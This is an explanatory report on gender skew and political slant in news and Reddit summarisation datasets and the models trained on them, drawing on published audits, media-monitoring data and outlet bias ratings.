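# Political and gender bias in text-summarisation datasets and in the models trained on them

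## What are summarisation models trained on, and what counts as a biased summary?

Automatic text summarisation uses computers to turn a long document into a short one that keeps the main content. Much of the research has used news articles, because news sites publish them in bulk and often include their own summaries. Today's summarisation programs are language models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce new text. They learn from examples, rather than from hand-written rules, which people in a story to mention and which side of a dispute to put first.

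Many of the examples used to train summarisation models come from summarisation datasets, which are collections of documents, each paired with a short summary. The model learns to imitate these summaries, which researchers call reference summaries. A dataset has a gender skew if women appear in it less often than men, or if women and men are associated with different subjects. It has a political slant if its coverage, choice of quotes or wording favours one side. A model can learn either bias and reproduce it in its summaries. But a summary can also be lopsided because it accurately reflects a lopsided article, and much of the difficulty in this field is in telling these two cases apart.

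### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Human writers mix the two, and *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) introduced two measures of the mixture. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to runs copied from the article. Density is the sum of the squared lengths of those runs, divided by the number of words in the summary, so long copied passages count for more. A ten-word summary with one copied run of three words and another of four has a coverage of (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. A summary made up of a single copied ten-word sentence has a coverage of 1 and a density of 10.

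An extractive system can favour a group only through its choice of what to copy, whereas an abstractive one can also change how people are described. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, print an example from XSum, their dataset of BBC stories. The article reports the deaths of a middle-aged man and a young girl when a light plane came down on a Portuguese beach. The reference summary describes them as a man and a child. This is good abstractive writing, but it omits the girl's sex and keeps the man's. One example can't establish a pattern, but it illustrates a kind of choice that does not arise in copying. Abstractive systems can also hallucinate, adding content that the source does not support.

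### The three stages of training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models in all three of the usual stages, so their paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, is a convenient guide to the process.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of general text, much of it from the web. It learns grammar and facts from this text, along with whatever associations between people and subjects the text contains.

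Developers then fine-tune the model on document-summary pairs, adjusting it so that the reference summary becomes more probable given the document. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this procedure does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor references along with good ones. Similarly, if a reference summary leaves out a woman who is central to the article, training treats her omission as correct.

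The last stage uses human feedback. Labellers read a post from the discussion site Reddit and picked the better of two candidate summaries. A separate model, the reward model, learned to predict their picks. It gives each summary a score r and predicts that summary A will beat summary B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The team then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to train the summariser to produce summaries with high scores. They subtracted a penalty that grew as its output diverged from that of the fine-tuned version.

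Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size, trained with fine-tuning alone, the figure was 43%. Some of this gain came from the summaries being longer, which labellers tended to prefer.

Feedback also brings the labellers' tastes into the model. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors as labellers and coached them towards its researchers' idea of a good summary. On a shared set of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another. When labellers rated summaries in detail, they scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but they did not separately score whose names or views had been left out.

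Training for purpose-built summarisers from around 2020 usually ended with fine-tuning on pairs of texts and summaries. General-purpose chat models, which now do a good deal of everyday summarising, are also trained on human feedback covering many tasks at once.

### Where the pairs come from

Fine-tuning on this scale requires many thousands of document-summary pairs. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations in the early 2000s, commissioned summaries, but too few to train on. Researchers therefore looked for short texts already written for other purposes.

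The best-known example is CNN/DailyMail, which was first built to test reading comprehension. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected articles from the two outlets' websites, along with the bullet points that accompany each story. They blanked out one name at a time in the bullet points and had models fill the gap from the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes how a small change to the script turned this into a summarisation dataset by restoring the full bullet points in their original order and joining them into a summary of each article.

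Narayan and his co-authors built XSum from BBC articles. They used each article's introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author, as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. The introductory sentence suits this purpose fairly well. *XL-Sum* (2021), which presents a later multilingual dataset built from BBC pages, contrasts such openings, which are meant to convey the main story, with headlines, which are meant to attract attention.

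XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the document, so any fact that the journalist gave only in that sentence is missing from the document. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites an analysis in which more than 70% of XSum's reference summaries contained material that the article did not support. A model that learns to imitate these summaries is therefore often trained to add unsupported material.

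The Newsroom dataset draws on 38 publishers. Grusky and his co-authors collected the descriptions that editors put in a web page's code for search engines and social media. They regard these as genuine summaries written for ordinary readers, and the styles vary considerably between publishers. Descriptions that appear under links on social media are presumably also written to attract clicks.

Each summary in the Multi-News dataset covers several documents. The dataset, introduced in *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019), comes from newser.com, where editors summarise other outlets' reporting and link to the originals. The source documents come from a wide range of outlets, with more than 1,500 websites each appearing at least five times. But 20 editors contributed 85% of the summaries on the site, so a model trained on Multi-News learns to imitate the summaries of a single newsroom.

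Reddit TL;DR takes its name from "too long; didn't read", the label people put on a short version of their own post. Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts and filtered them heavily, keeping those that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries within a narrow range of lengths. About two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships. The researchers warn that the lightly moderated posts often contain offensive material or reflect social biases, and that their models can reproduce both.

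| Dataset | Size | Dates | Length of summary | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles | 2007 (CNN) or 2010 (Daily Mail) to April 2015 | 56 words on average | Hermann and colleagues; Fabbri and colleagues |
| XSum | 226,711 articles | 2010–2017 | 23 words on average | Narayan and colleagues |
| Newsroom | 1,321,995 articles | 1998–2017 | 27 words on average | Grusky and colleagues |
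| Multi-News | 56,216 summaries, each of 2 to 10 articles | released 2019 | 264 words on average | Fabbri and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR, filtered | 123,169 posts | released 2020 | 24 to 48 tokens | Stiennon and colleagues |

These collections are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use them. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses the Reddit posts to test a refinement of human-feedback training. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) converts XSum into a dataset for Hindi, so editorial decisions the BBC made in 2012 still shape summarisers, including some in languages other than English.

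### The trouble with highlights

Researchers commonly treat the CNN/DailyMail bullets, or "highlights", as correct summaries. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which presents a broad benchmark called HELM, uses them as the ground truth for its summarisation test. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* objects that the bullets were "never meant to be a real summary". They worked well for a reading-comprehension test, but problems arose when researchers reused them for summarisation.

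Bachey, Rodrigues and Bossard (2025), in *Étude critique du corpus CNN/DailyMail pour le résumé automatique*, go further and argue that highlights seem intended to draw the reader in. They examine a randomly chosen CNN story about the Turkish singer Kayahan, which opens with his death from cancer at 66. The three highlights omit his death but mention his much-loved pop songs, his first cancer diagnosis in 1990 and his last performance in February.

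Stiennon and colleagues had already found a likely reason. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article to its highlights, which surprised the team, so they checked. In the 20 cases where the preference was very strong, the highlights omitted a key point in 13 and contained information absent from the article in 10. Editors often write highlights for readers who have just read the headline, but the dataset does not include headlines.

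Bachey and her co-authors also collected three 50-word summaries of each article from volunteers, who followed a set of instructions. They compared the texts using ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much wording two texts share. For articles typical of the dataset, the volunteers' summaries overlapped more with one another (0.227 for single words) than with the highlights (0.182). There was no clear difference for a second sample, chosen because automatic systems performed unevenly on it.

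The evidence that highlights make poor summaries is fairly strong, but the evidence about the motive behind them is weaker. It rests on the bullets' style and the lack of any known guidelines for writing them. *Neural Extractive Summarization with Side Information* (2017) repeats a kinder explanation, that CNN's highlights let readers gather the news quickly. The highlights could easily serve both purposes. For bias, the motive matters less than the missing headline. An editor may leave the main person out of the bullets because the headline already names her, and a model trained without the headline learns from the omission but not the reason for it.

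### Three standards for an unbiased summary

Calling a summary biased implies some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. At least three such ideas are in use, and they conflict.

Suppose a newspaper article about a port strike names ten people, eight men and two women, and the summary has room for five. The five who matter most to the story are all men: the union leader, the port's chief executive, the transport minister, the mediator and the judge who ruled on the strike. The two women are a café owner and a lorry driver, who describe the disruption near the end of the article.

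If the standard is faithfulness to the source, whatever its skew, the right summary names five men and no women. A proportional summary would name four men and one woman, because women make up a fifth of the people in the article. An equal summary would name three men and two women, the closest to an even split.

If the mediator were instead a woman and the lorry driver a man, the faithful summary would have four men and one woman, which is also the proportional answer. A model that dropped the mediator and kept the lorry driver would fail all three standards, but it might have made an ordinary mistake. Choosing five of the ten names at random would leave out both women in 56 of the 252 possible draws, or 22% of the time. Only a pattern over many summaries can show bias in the model, and researchers need formal measures to identify one.

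Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, argue for faithfulness, meaning that a summariser should reflect its source without amplifying the source's bias. A system that corrected an imbalance in the article would have to misrepresent it, and would be less useful to people who read the summary to learn what the article says. If a newspaper interviewed only men, the newspaper is responsible for that imbalance. However, faithfulness depends on knowing what is important in the source, and people often disagree about that. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a study in which annotators marked the most important sentences in each document. On average, a majority agreed on only 0.6 sentences per document. A model could therefore consistently favour men while each of its summaries, taken alone, looked defensible.

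Proportionality is most convincing as a standard when the source is a collection of voices, such as product reviews, a parliamentary debate or several outlets' reports on one dispute, because the balance of opinion is part of the content. If thirty of a hundred reviews are hostile, a summary containing only praise is wrong even if every sentence in it is accurate. Proportionality can also be checked by counting. Steen and Markert use a similar approach in one of their measures, which compares the balance of male and female words in the summaries with the balance in the articles. But counting treats a passing mention and a leading role alike, and strict proportionality can exclude small groups. A group that makes up one in twenty speakers would get a quarter of a place in a five-person summary, which rounds down to none.

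The argument for equality is that the source may itself be unbalanced, because of an old injustice or just because of whom the reporter could reach. A summary that follows either of the other two standards passes that imbalance on to readers who will never open the article. HELM uses the equality standard when it measures bias, with an even split between groups as its baseline. The argument also applies to politics. A voter reading about a debate between two candidates has good reason to want equal space for both, even if one of them talked for twice as long. The drawback is that the summariser must depart from the balance of its source, and sometimes it cannot do so honestly. If an article names ten men and no women, a summary can achieve an even split only by making something up. Someone also has to decide which groups or opinions are entitled to a share, which is easy with two candidates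 and much harder with a scientific question on which nearly all the experts agree.

The harms differ as well. When a model leaves people out because of their group, Steen and Markert call the result an allocative harm, meaning an unfair distribution of some good, in this case visibility. The harm grows as more people get their news through automatic summaries. Hallucinated people do similar damage if they come mostly from one group, and they also make the summary false. A summary that gets the proportions wrong misleads readers about how many people hold a view, so a widespread objection can look like a fringe one. A summary that fails on equality may tell readers nothing untrue about the article, but people who were scarce in the original coverage remain scarce in the summary.

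## How are women and men represented in the news datasets?

Articles in the best-known news datasets mention men more often than women. Steen and Markert found that 62% of the gendered words in CNN/DailyMail articles and 74% of those in XSum articles were male.

Steen and Markert used the word list from HELM, which has twenty pairs such as she and he, mother and father, niece and nephew. The list leaves out names and titles, so a woman mentioned only by name adds nothing to the count, while a man called "he" five times adds five. The percentages therefore roughly measure how much attention each sex gets, not how many men and women are in the news. They also come from only about 4% of CNN/DailyMail and 5% of XSum. Steen and Markert list 11,490 CNN/DailyMail articles and 11,334 XSum articles, which exactly match the sizes of the portions reserved for testing models, according to the dataset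 pages of Hugging Face and TensorFlow. The training articles could differ a little.

The published figures for CNN/DailyMail are also inconsistent. If 62% of the gendered words are male, 38% should be female, but a table in the same paper gives 34%. (The XSum figures, 74% and 26%, add up to 100%.) Judging by other numbers in the table, the 34% seems to be the error. Steen and Markert scored a trivial summariser that copies the first three sentences of each article. The score is the gap between the male share of gendered words in its summaries and a reference share. Measured against an even split, the gap is 0.12, so the copied sentences are 62% male. Measured against the articles, it is 0.00, so the articles must be about 62% male too. If the articles were 66% male, as the 34% figure implies, the gap would be 0.04. The scores of three other simulated summarisers also fit 62%, allowing for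 rounding.

Steen and Markert do not explain the 34%. It could be a slip, or an average of each article's percentage, which would be lower than the pooled figure if articles about women contain more gendered words. Either way, 38% is the safer number.

### Sport and family

Steen and Markert tested whether men and women appear in different kinds of story. They sorted the articles into those with more male words than female and those with more female words than male, then used a method called Fightin' Words to find other words that were unusually common in one group.

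The method starts with a word's odds in each group, meaning its number of occurrences divided by the occurrences of all other words. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, then divides by an estimate of the random error to get a z-score:

z = (ln odds_F − ln odds_M) / √(1/(y_F + 0.01) + 1/(y_M + 0.01))

Here y_F and y_M are the word's counts in the female-majority and male-majority articles. The 0.01 is a smoothing prior, added to every count, including those in the odds, so that a word missing from one group does not produce an infinite score. If each group contains a million words, a word that occurs 200 times in the female group and 100 times in the male group gets a z-score of about 5.7. A word that occurs twice in the female group and once in the male group has nearly the same ratio, but its z-score is only about 0.6. By chance alone, a score would fall above 1.96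 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time.

In both datasets, "league", "season", "club" and "united" are among the ten words most typical of male-majority articles. XSum's ten also include the opening and closing parentheses, which sports reporters use for results. The words typical of female-majority articles include "husband" in both datasets, "baby" in CNN/DailyMail, and "children", "parents" and "health" in XSum. Steen and Markert also compared matching words across the groups and found that "mother" is much more frequent in female-majority articles than "father" is in male-majority ones, with a z-score of 38.5 in CNN/DailyMail.

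These scores measure how reliable a difference is, not how large it is. In CNN/DailyMail, "the" and "league" both score 33.75 as markers of male-majority articles. "The" is so common that even a slight difference in its use gets a high score.

Steen and Markert then labelled articles as sport or family by counting keywords, and calculated the female share of gendered words in each group.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
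|---|---|---|
| Articles counted | 11,490 | 11,334 |
| Labelled sport | 4,222 | 3,712 |
| Labelled family | 4,317 | 2,330 |
| Female share, all articles | 34% (probably 38%) | 26% |
| Female share, sport | 14% | 14% |
| Female share, family | 49% | 36% |

The labels are deliberately crude. "Shot" is a sport keyword, so a report on a police shooting could be labelled as sport, and a man's trial for killing his wife could easily be labelled as family. Some family keywords, such as "mother" and "boys", are also among the gendered words counted. Still, it is striking that women do not reach half even in the family articles.

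Sport explains much of the skew in CNN/DailyMail but much less in XSum. If sport articles contain as many gendered words as other articles, removing them would raise XSum's female share only from 26% to about 32%. CNN/DailyMail's would rise to between 46% and 52%, depending on which overall figure is right. These estimates are rough because Steen and Markert do not report how many gendered words each group contains.

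### Words that appear near women and men

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, looked at gender in a different way, by checking which words turn up close to gendered ones. For each word w, they estimated the probability of finding it near a female word, P(w|f), and near a male word, P(w|m). The word's bias score is

bias(w) = log(P(w|f) / P(w|m))

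A positive score means the word leans female, and a negative score means it leans male. "Near" means within ten words on either side. The score is designed to adjust for how common male and female words are, so in principle a dataset could mention men three times as often as women and still score zero. The score measures what the articles associate with each sex, whereas Steen and Markert's percentages measure how often each sex is mentioned.

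To score a whole dataset, Bordia and Bowman averaged the scores of all its words, ignoring plus and minus signs. CNN/DailyMail scored 0.72, lower than the two other datasets they tested. The Penn Treebank, which includes news and technical writing, scored 0.83, and WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia, scored 0.80. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, 0.72 means a typical word was about twice as likely to appear near words for one sex as near words for the other. Bordia and Bowman attributed CNN/DailyMail's lower score to its wider range of subjects, including entertainment, health and travel.

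That average probably overstates the bias, because rare words count as much as common ones and can appear near male or female words by chance. The comparison between collections is also shaky, because the size of the gap depends on the version of the measure. When Bordia and Bowman used a version that gives nearby words more weight and has no fixed limit on distance, the ranking stayed the same but the gap was much larger, with CNN/DailyMail scoring 0.77 and the others 3.81 and 3.70.

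Some of the scores for single words in CNN/DailyMail follow gender stereotypes. "Makeup" (1.60), "waist" (1.33) and "divorced" (0.68) lean female, while "barrister" (−1.35), "resignation" (−0.95) and "lawyer" (−0.39) lean male. However, "cooking" (−0.48) leans male, "scholarship" (0.80) leans female, and "executive" is almost neutral.

Bordia and Bowman sampled one sentence in a hundred from a dataset they call CNN/Daily Mail. They describe it as 219,506 Daily Mail articles, so their results may be weak evidence about CNN. They also count "wife" as a male word and "husband" as a female one, perhaps because stories about men mention their wives. This could affect the scores of words related to marriage.

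### How much of the skew comes from journalism?

The datasets may be skewed simply because the news is. The best evidence comes from the Global Media Monitoring Project, whose volunteers record who appears in one day's news every five years. WACC's *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the latest round, held on 6 May 2025, which covered 30,049 stories and 58,563 people in 94 countries. Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in traditional media (newspapers, radio and television) and 29% on news websites. Their share in traditional media was 24% in both 2010 and 2015, and journalists wrote most of the CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles between those years.

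The datasets are therefore no more male than the world's news. The comparison is loose, because the Global Media Monitoring Project counts people and Steen and Markert counted words. Women also make up a larger share of people in the news in the datasets' home countries than they do worldwide. In North America the share is about four in ten, according to the project's *GMMP 2025 Highlights of Findings* (2025). For the UK, its *England, Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales National Report* (2025) gives 36% in traditional media and 42% on news websites, though the website figure was only 27% in 2020. Compared with these figures, the share of women in XSum, which comes entirely from the BBC, looks rather low, and the share in CNN/DailyMail looks about normal. In sport, the female share of 14% in both datasets is close to the 15% that the project found in sports news worldwide.

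Separating journalists' choices from the events they cover is harder. Politics allows a partial check, because the make-up of parliament is known. In 2025 women were 35% of the people in British political stories and 40% of members of parliament. Their share of the news was 15 points short of half, and the imbalance in parliament could account for 10 of those points. In 2020 women were 25% of the people in the stories and 35% of members, so parliament could account for 15 points of a 25-point shortfall. On these figures, most of the gap reflects who held office, but a substantial part comes from coverage. These proportions are approximate, since political stories also feature foreign leaders, councillors and voters, and ministers get more attention than backbenchers.

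A single appointment can also change women's share of the people in the news. In British economic news, that share stayed at around 27% from 2010 to 2020, then rose to 38% in 2025. The British monitors think this was probably because Rachel Reeves had become Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister.

Other differences are harder to explain by the events being reported. The British monitors found that journalists identified 31% of the women in their stories by family status, such as wife or mother, but only 17% of the men. Men in the news have families too, so the gap seems to come from how journalists write. It also matches the family words that distinguish female-majority articles in the datasets.

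Macharia and colleagues also report that in 2025 women made up 29% of the people in stories by female reporters and 24% in stories by male reporters. Part of that gap could come from the topics reporters cover, because women reported only 17% of sports stories in traditional media. In sport, it is also hard to separate the effect of the events themselves from editors' choices. Men's matches may draw bigger crowds, but an editor still decides whether to send anyone to the women's match. We can't tell how much of the 14% comes from editors' choices by counting the people in the coverage.

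A higher share of women does not always mean more equal treatment. One of the British monitors' case studies is the lead story on the Daily Mail's website on the monitoring day, about the Met Gala, a celebrity fundraiser in New York. It had more than 100 pictures, mostly of women, with comments on their waists, cleavage and weight loss. The theme that year was menswear, but only five men appeared, at the bottom of the page. About 70% of the articles in CNN/DailyMail come from the Daily Mail. The Met Gala story is ten years newer than anything in the dataset, but if the Daily Mail covered celebrities in the same way earlier, that would help explain why CNN/DailyMail has both a larger female share than XSum and female-leaning words such as "makeup" and "waist".

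### Articles and their reference summaries

Steen and Markert counted words only in the articles, so their figures do not show whether the reference summaries are more or less male than the articles.

There is some reason to suspect that the summaries mention proportionally more men than the articles do. The monitoring project finds that women mostly appear in the news as ordinary people who give an opinion or describe what they saw, and much less often as experts or spokespeople. An editor writing three bullet points would probably leave out a bystander before an expert or spokesperson. An easy first test would be to apply the same word list to the articles and their summaries. In XSum, where a summary may contain no pronouns, researchers would also need to count names.

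Counting gendered words would also miss some failures. Hugging Face's page for CNN/DailyMail shows a sample article about an American woman who died aboard a cruise ship. The article contains four female words and its highlights contain one. Neither contains any male words, so the balance is identical. But the highlights mention her diabetes and hypertension and leave out her death.

### What the documentation says about gender

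Hugging Face publishes a "dataset card" with each dataset, describing its contents and known problems. The card for CNN/DailyMail has a short section on bias, which cites Bordia and Bowman's finding that the dataset is slightly less biased than the other two, with some evidence of bias around words such as "fragile". "Fragile" scores 0.44, well below "makeup" and "waist". The card doesn't give figures for how often women and men appear, so a developer who relied on it would not learn that men account for more than 60% of the gendered words.

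The documentation for XSum is less detailed. On its main Hugging Face card, the bias section contains only the words "More Information Needed". A second card, Hugging Face's *xsum.json*, written for a text-generation benchmark called GEM, has "unsure" as the answer to whether the dataset has documented biases. It includes a warning that the BBC's selection biases carry over into the dataset, but doesn't specify them.

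The blank section is weak evidence of neglect by XSum's creators. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, explain that Hugging Face fills every new card with that phrase to encourage people to add information. Card writers are often volunteers who did not help build the dataset and may not know the answers. But anyone can update a card later, and Steen and Markert's 74% would be an obvious addition.

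## What political slant do the news and web datasets carry?

Political slant is harder to measure than gender because no short list of words separates left from right the way "she" and "he" separate women from men. There also seems to be no published audit of political slant in CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom or Reddit TL;DR, so the evidence has to come from the outlets and forums that supplied the text.

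Slant can enter a dataset when its creators choose which outlets or forums to include, when those outlets choose which events to report and whom to quote, and when their journalists choose the wording. In the case of the port strike, the creators might include a business newspaper but not a trade-union one. The business paper might report the queues of lorries but omit the pay cut that started the dispute. Its reporter might write that the union "threatened" rather than "announced" another stoppage.

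### Rating whole outlets

Researchers usually start with an outlet rating, which labels a whole publication as left, centre or right. AllSides, an American company, scores outlets from −6 (far left) to +6 (far right). Scores between −1 and +1 count as Center, scores from 1 to 3 on either side as Lean Left or Lean Right, and anything further out as Left or Right. It runs blind surveys, in which hundreds of people judge stories and headlines with the branding removed. It also runs editorial reviews, in which a small panel from the left, centre and right reads more of the outlet's work.

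Media-bias raters can disagree widely about the same outlet, as they do about the *Daily Mail*. AllSides' *Daily Mail* page gives the newspaper 1.48, or Lean Right. Media Bias/Fact Check, another American rater, calls it Right, citing its choice of stories, its coverage of immigration and its editorial framing. Ad Fontes Media's *Daily Mail Bias and Reliability* rates it "Middle", with a score of 4.60 on a scale from −42 to 42. At Ad Fontes, three analysts, one each from the left, right and centre, score individual articles. In *Why is Daily Mail where it is on the Media Bias Chart?*, the company says that among the articles it rates poorly, most of the biased ones lean right, some very strongly, and that critics remember these. Presumably many ordinary reports pull the average back towards the middle.

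The result also depends on who is rating and when. In an April 2024 survey, Republicans and independents rated CNN's website Lean Left, while Democrats rated it Center, according to AllSides' *CNN Digital* page. An earlier survey, in February 2023, had produced a surprising Center rating. AllSides suspected that the sample had skewed the result, because CNN's homepage was full of stories about President Biden's handling of classified documents on the days the sample was collected.

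The ratings are also hard to apply to the summarisation datasets because they are specific to a country and a date. AllSides' ratings reflect the average view of Americans, according to its *Media Bias* page, and Ad Fontes Media's *White Paper* (2021) defines its categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials. But the Daily Mail and the BBC are British, and a British Conservative can defend tax-funded health care without sounding left-wing in Britain.

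### Why an article may not share its publisher's label

Labelling a large dataset by hand is expensive, so researchers often give every article its publisher's political rating. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) labels its FairNews dataset this way and acknowledges that the method may miss differences between articles from the same outlet. Two estimates of how often such labels are wrong contradict each other.

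In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. AllSides had labelled each article left, centre or right, and only 1,080 of these labels (3.11%) differed from the outlet's own label. By contrast, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* that 70% of the variation in slant among political articles lies within outlets. Differences between outlets' averages account for the other 30%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.30) between an article's slant and its outlet's average.

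Differences in method explain much of the conflict. AllSides picks articles to show how the left, centre and right cover a story, so it probably favours typical examples of each outlet's politics, and it sorts them into coarse categories. Braghieri and colleagues chose articles at random and had two experts rate them on a seven-point scale, showing them only the title and text. Their estimate is the better guide to summarisation datasets because the creators of those datasets gather articles in bulk. Even so, it may overstate how well a publisher's label describes its articles, since it leaves out sport and celebrity news, which fill much of CNN/DailyMail and often have no political slant.

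In one sample of American news, a language model classed at least 38% of the articles from left- and right-leaning outlets as neutral. This is a rough calculation from figures in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 1,000 articles from each of 15 outlets (five left, five centre, five right) and kept 13,777. The model classed 8,381 of these as neutral. Even if all 5,000 articles from the centrist outlets were kept and classed as neutral, 3,381 of the other 8,777 articles were neutral too.

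The difference between news and opinion can be larger than the difference between outlets. Braghieri and colleagues trained a language model on their experts' ratings and used it to score about a million political articles from 2019 on a scale from −2.5 (left) to +2.5 (right). The average New York Times article was 0.88 points to the left of the average Fox News article, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way. Among opinion pieces, 43% scored 2 or more in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. A dataset's slant may therefore depend as much on whether it includes opinion columns as on which outlets it draws from.

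Publishers' labels can also mislead classifiers trained to detect slant. Baly and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to label articles as left, centre or right. Its accuracy was 80% when its training data included other articles from the same outlets, but 37% when the outlets were new to it, which is worse than giving every article the most common label (42%). BERT had apparently learned to recognise outlets rather than politics. In a separate test, it picked the correct outlet out of 73 for 80% of articles.

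To correct this, the team trained BERT on sets of three articles. For each starting article a, they chose an article p with the same slant from a different outlet, and an article n with a different slant from the same outlet. The model turns each article into a list of numbers, and the training reduces

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

where D is the distance between two articles and ε is a small margin. Training therefore pulls articles with the same politics together and pushes articles from the same outlet apart if their politics differ. Accuracy on new outlets rose to 51%. It reached 72% when the researchers added the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers, but those profiles describe the outlet's audience, not the article.

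Newer language models can make a similar mistake. When a model in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025) was told which channel had published each YouTube video, it relabelled even titles with no political content to match the channel's ideology. Models' ratings of outlets may also be skewed. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) reports that GPT-4, given only outlets' web addresses, rated them slightly further left than Media Bias/Fact Check did.

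### The outlets and forums in each dataset

A current bias rating can be misleading for an old dataset, as CNN's ratings show. AllSides rated CNN's website Center in 2013, close to the border with Lean Left. It moved CNN to Lean Left in 2018, to Left in 2021 and back to Lean Left in 2023. The articles in CNN/DailyMail end in April 2015, before the first of these changes. Much of the evidence for the later ratings concerns coverage of Donald Trump, who announced his 2016 presidential campaign two months after the dataset ends.

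AllSides reviewed the Daily Mail from 2021 onwards, also years after the dataset's articles were published. However, the newspaper has traditionally supported the Conservatives, so it probably leaned right in the earlier period.

Weighting CNN's November 2023 score of −1.30 and the Daily Mail's 1.48 by their numbers of articles gives an average of about +0.65, which AllSides would call Center. But that average could hide a lean to the left in stories about American politics and to the right in stories about British politics. If BERT can recognise an outlet from its prose, a summarisation model probably can too, and it may learn two house styles instead of one neutral style.

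XSum's articles all come from the BBC, so no other outlet offsets any slant. AllSides rates the BBC's website Center, but its reviews have moved between Center and Lean Left for years. In AllSides' *Survey* of American readers, the BBC averaged −1.31 on a scale from −9 to +9, just inside Lean Left. A six-person panel then read more of its work and kept it at Center. Media Bias/Fact Check's *BBC* page notes criticism from both the left and the right. Criticism from both sides does not prove that the BBC is balanced, since one side may have the better case, or each may be right about different subjects.

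XSum also reflects British politics from 2010 to 2017, when Conservatives led the government for almost the whole period. Even fair reporting would quote more Conservative ministers than Labour ones, and a model trained on it could learn to associate Conservatives with making decisions and Labour politicians with objecting to them.

Newsroom's 38 publishers make it broader, but not necessarily balanced. AllSides' *Media Bias* page currently rates ABC News, the Associated Press, NBC News and the news pages of the New York Times as Lean Left, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal's news pages as Center, and the New York Post as Right. Braghieri and colleagues scored articles from about 100 of the most visited American outlets. About 37% of the articles scored zero, and three quarters of the rest leaned left. The average was slightly left of centre, at −0.21. If Newsroom's publishers resemble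 these outlets, its political stories probably lean a little to the left by recent American standards. This inference is weak for its older articles, which go back to 1998.

Ratings of news outlets do not cover Reddit forums. Partisan news-sharing on Reddit is concentrated in a small share of its communities, so a dataset's slant depends more on which forums it includes than on the politics of the average user. The filtered Reddit TL;DR dataset is mostly about relationships, so it probably contains little party politics. Assumptions about marriage, money and work are common in it, but a left-right scale measures them poorly.

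### Choosing stories and choosing words

One way to measure selection is to compare what different outlets report about the same subjects. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) represents each outlet by what it says about pairs of people or organisations. A classifier then predicts the outlet's left, centre or right rating from that information. The method covers content that rating a single article would miss, but it still uses the raters' judgements as the correct answers.

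Left- and right-leaning news articles in the United States tend to cover different subjects. Braghieri and colleagues found that scandals involving Democrats were the most over-represented topic among right-leaning articles, and scandals involving Republicans the most under-represented. Left-leaning articles gave more space to the environment, policing and gender, and right-leaning ones to the economy and social policy. "Women" was among the title words that best predicted a left-leaning article, so adding or removing outlets to change a dataset's politics could also change how often women appear in it. These results partly reflect how slant was measured, because the experts judging it were told to consider which issues an article covered.

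To measure wording, researchers can compare a text with the phrases that politicians use. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) does this for text written by language models, using two-word phrases from speeches in the US Congress. The comparison relies on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when two texts use phrases in the same proportions and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have no phrases in common:

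score = JSD(text, Democrats) − JSD(text, Republicans)

A negative score means the text is closer to the Democrats' language. Suppose Democrats say "estate tax" 90% of the time and "death tax" 10% of the time, while Republicans do the reverse. An article that uses "estate tax" 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.05 from the Democrats and 0.30 from the Republicans, so its score is −0.25.

A list of American phrases would miss much of the slant in XSum and the Daily Mail. During the years both cover, British politicians argued over whether to call a cut in housing benefit a "bedroom tax" or the end of a "spare room subsidy". Neither phrase is likely to come up in Congress. The method would also need to exclude quotations, because otherwise a reporter who quoted a Republican would appear to share the speaker's politics.

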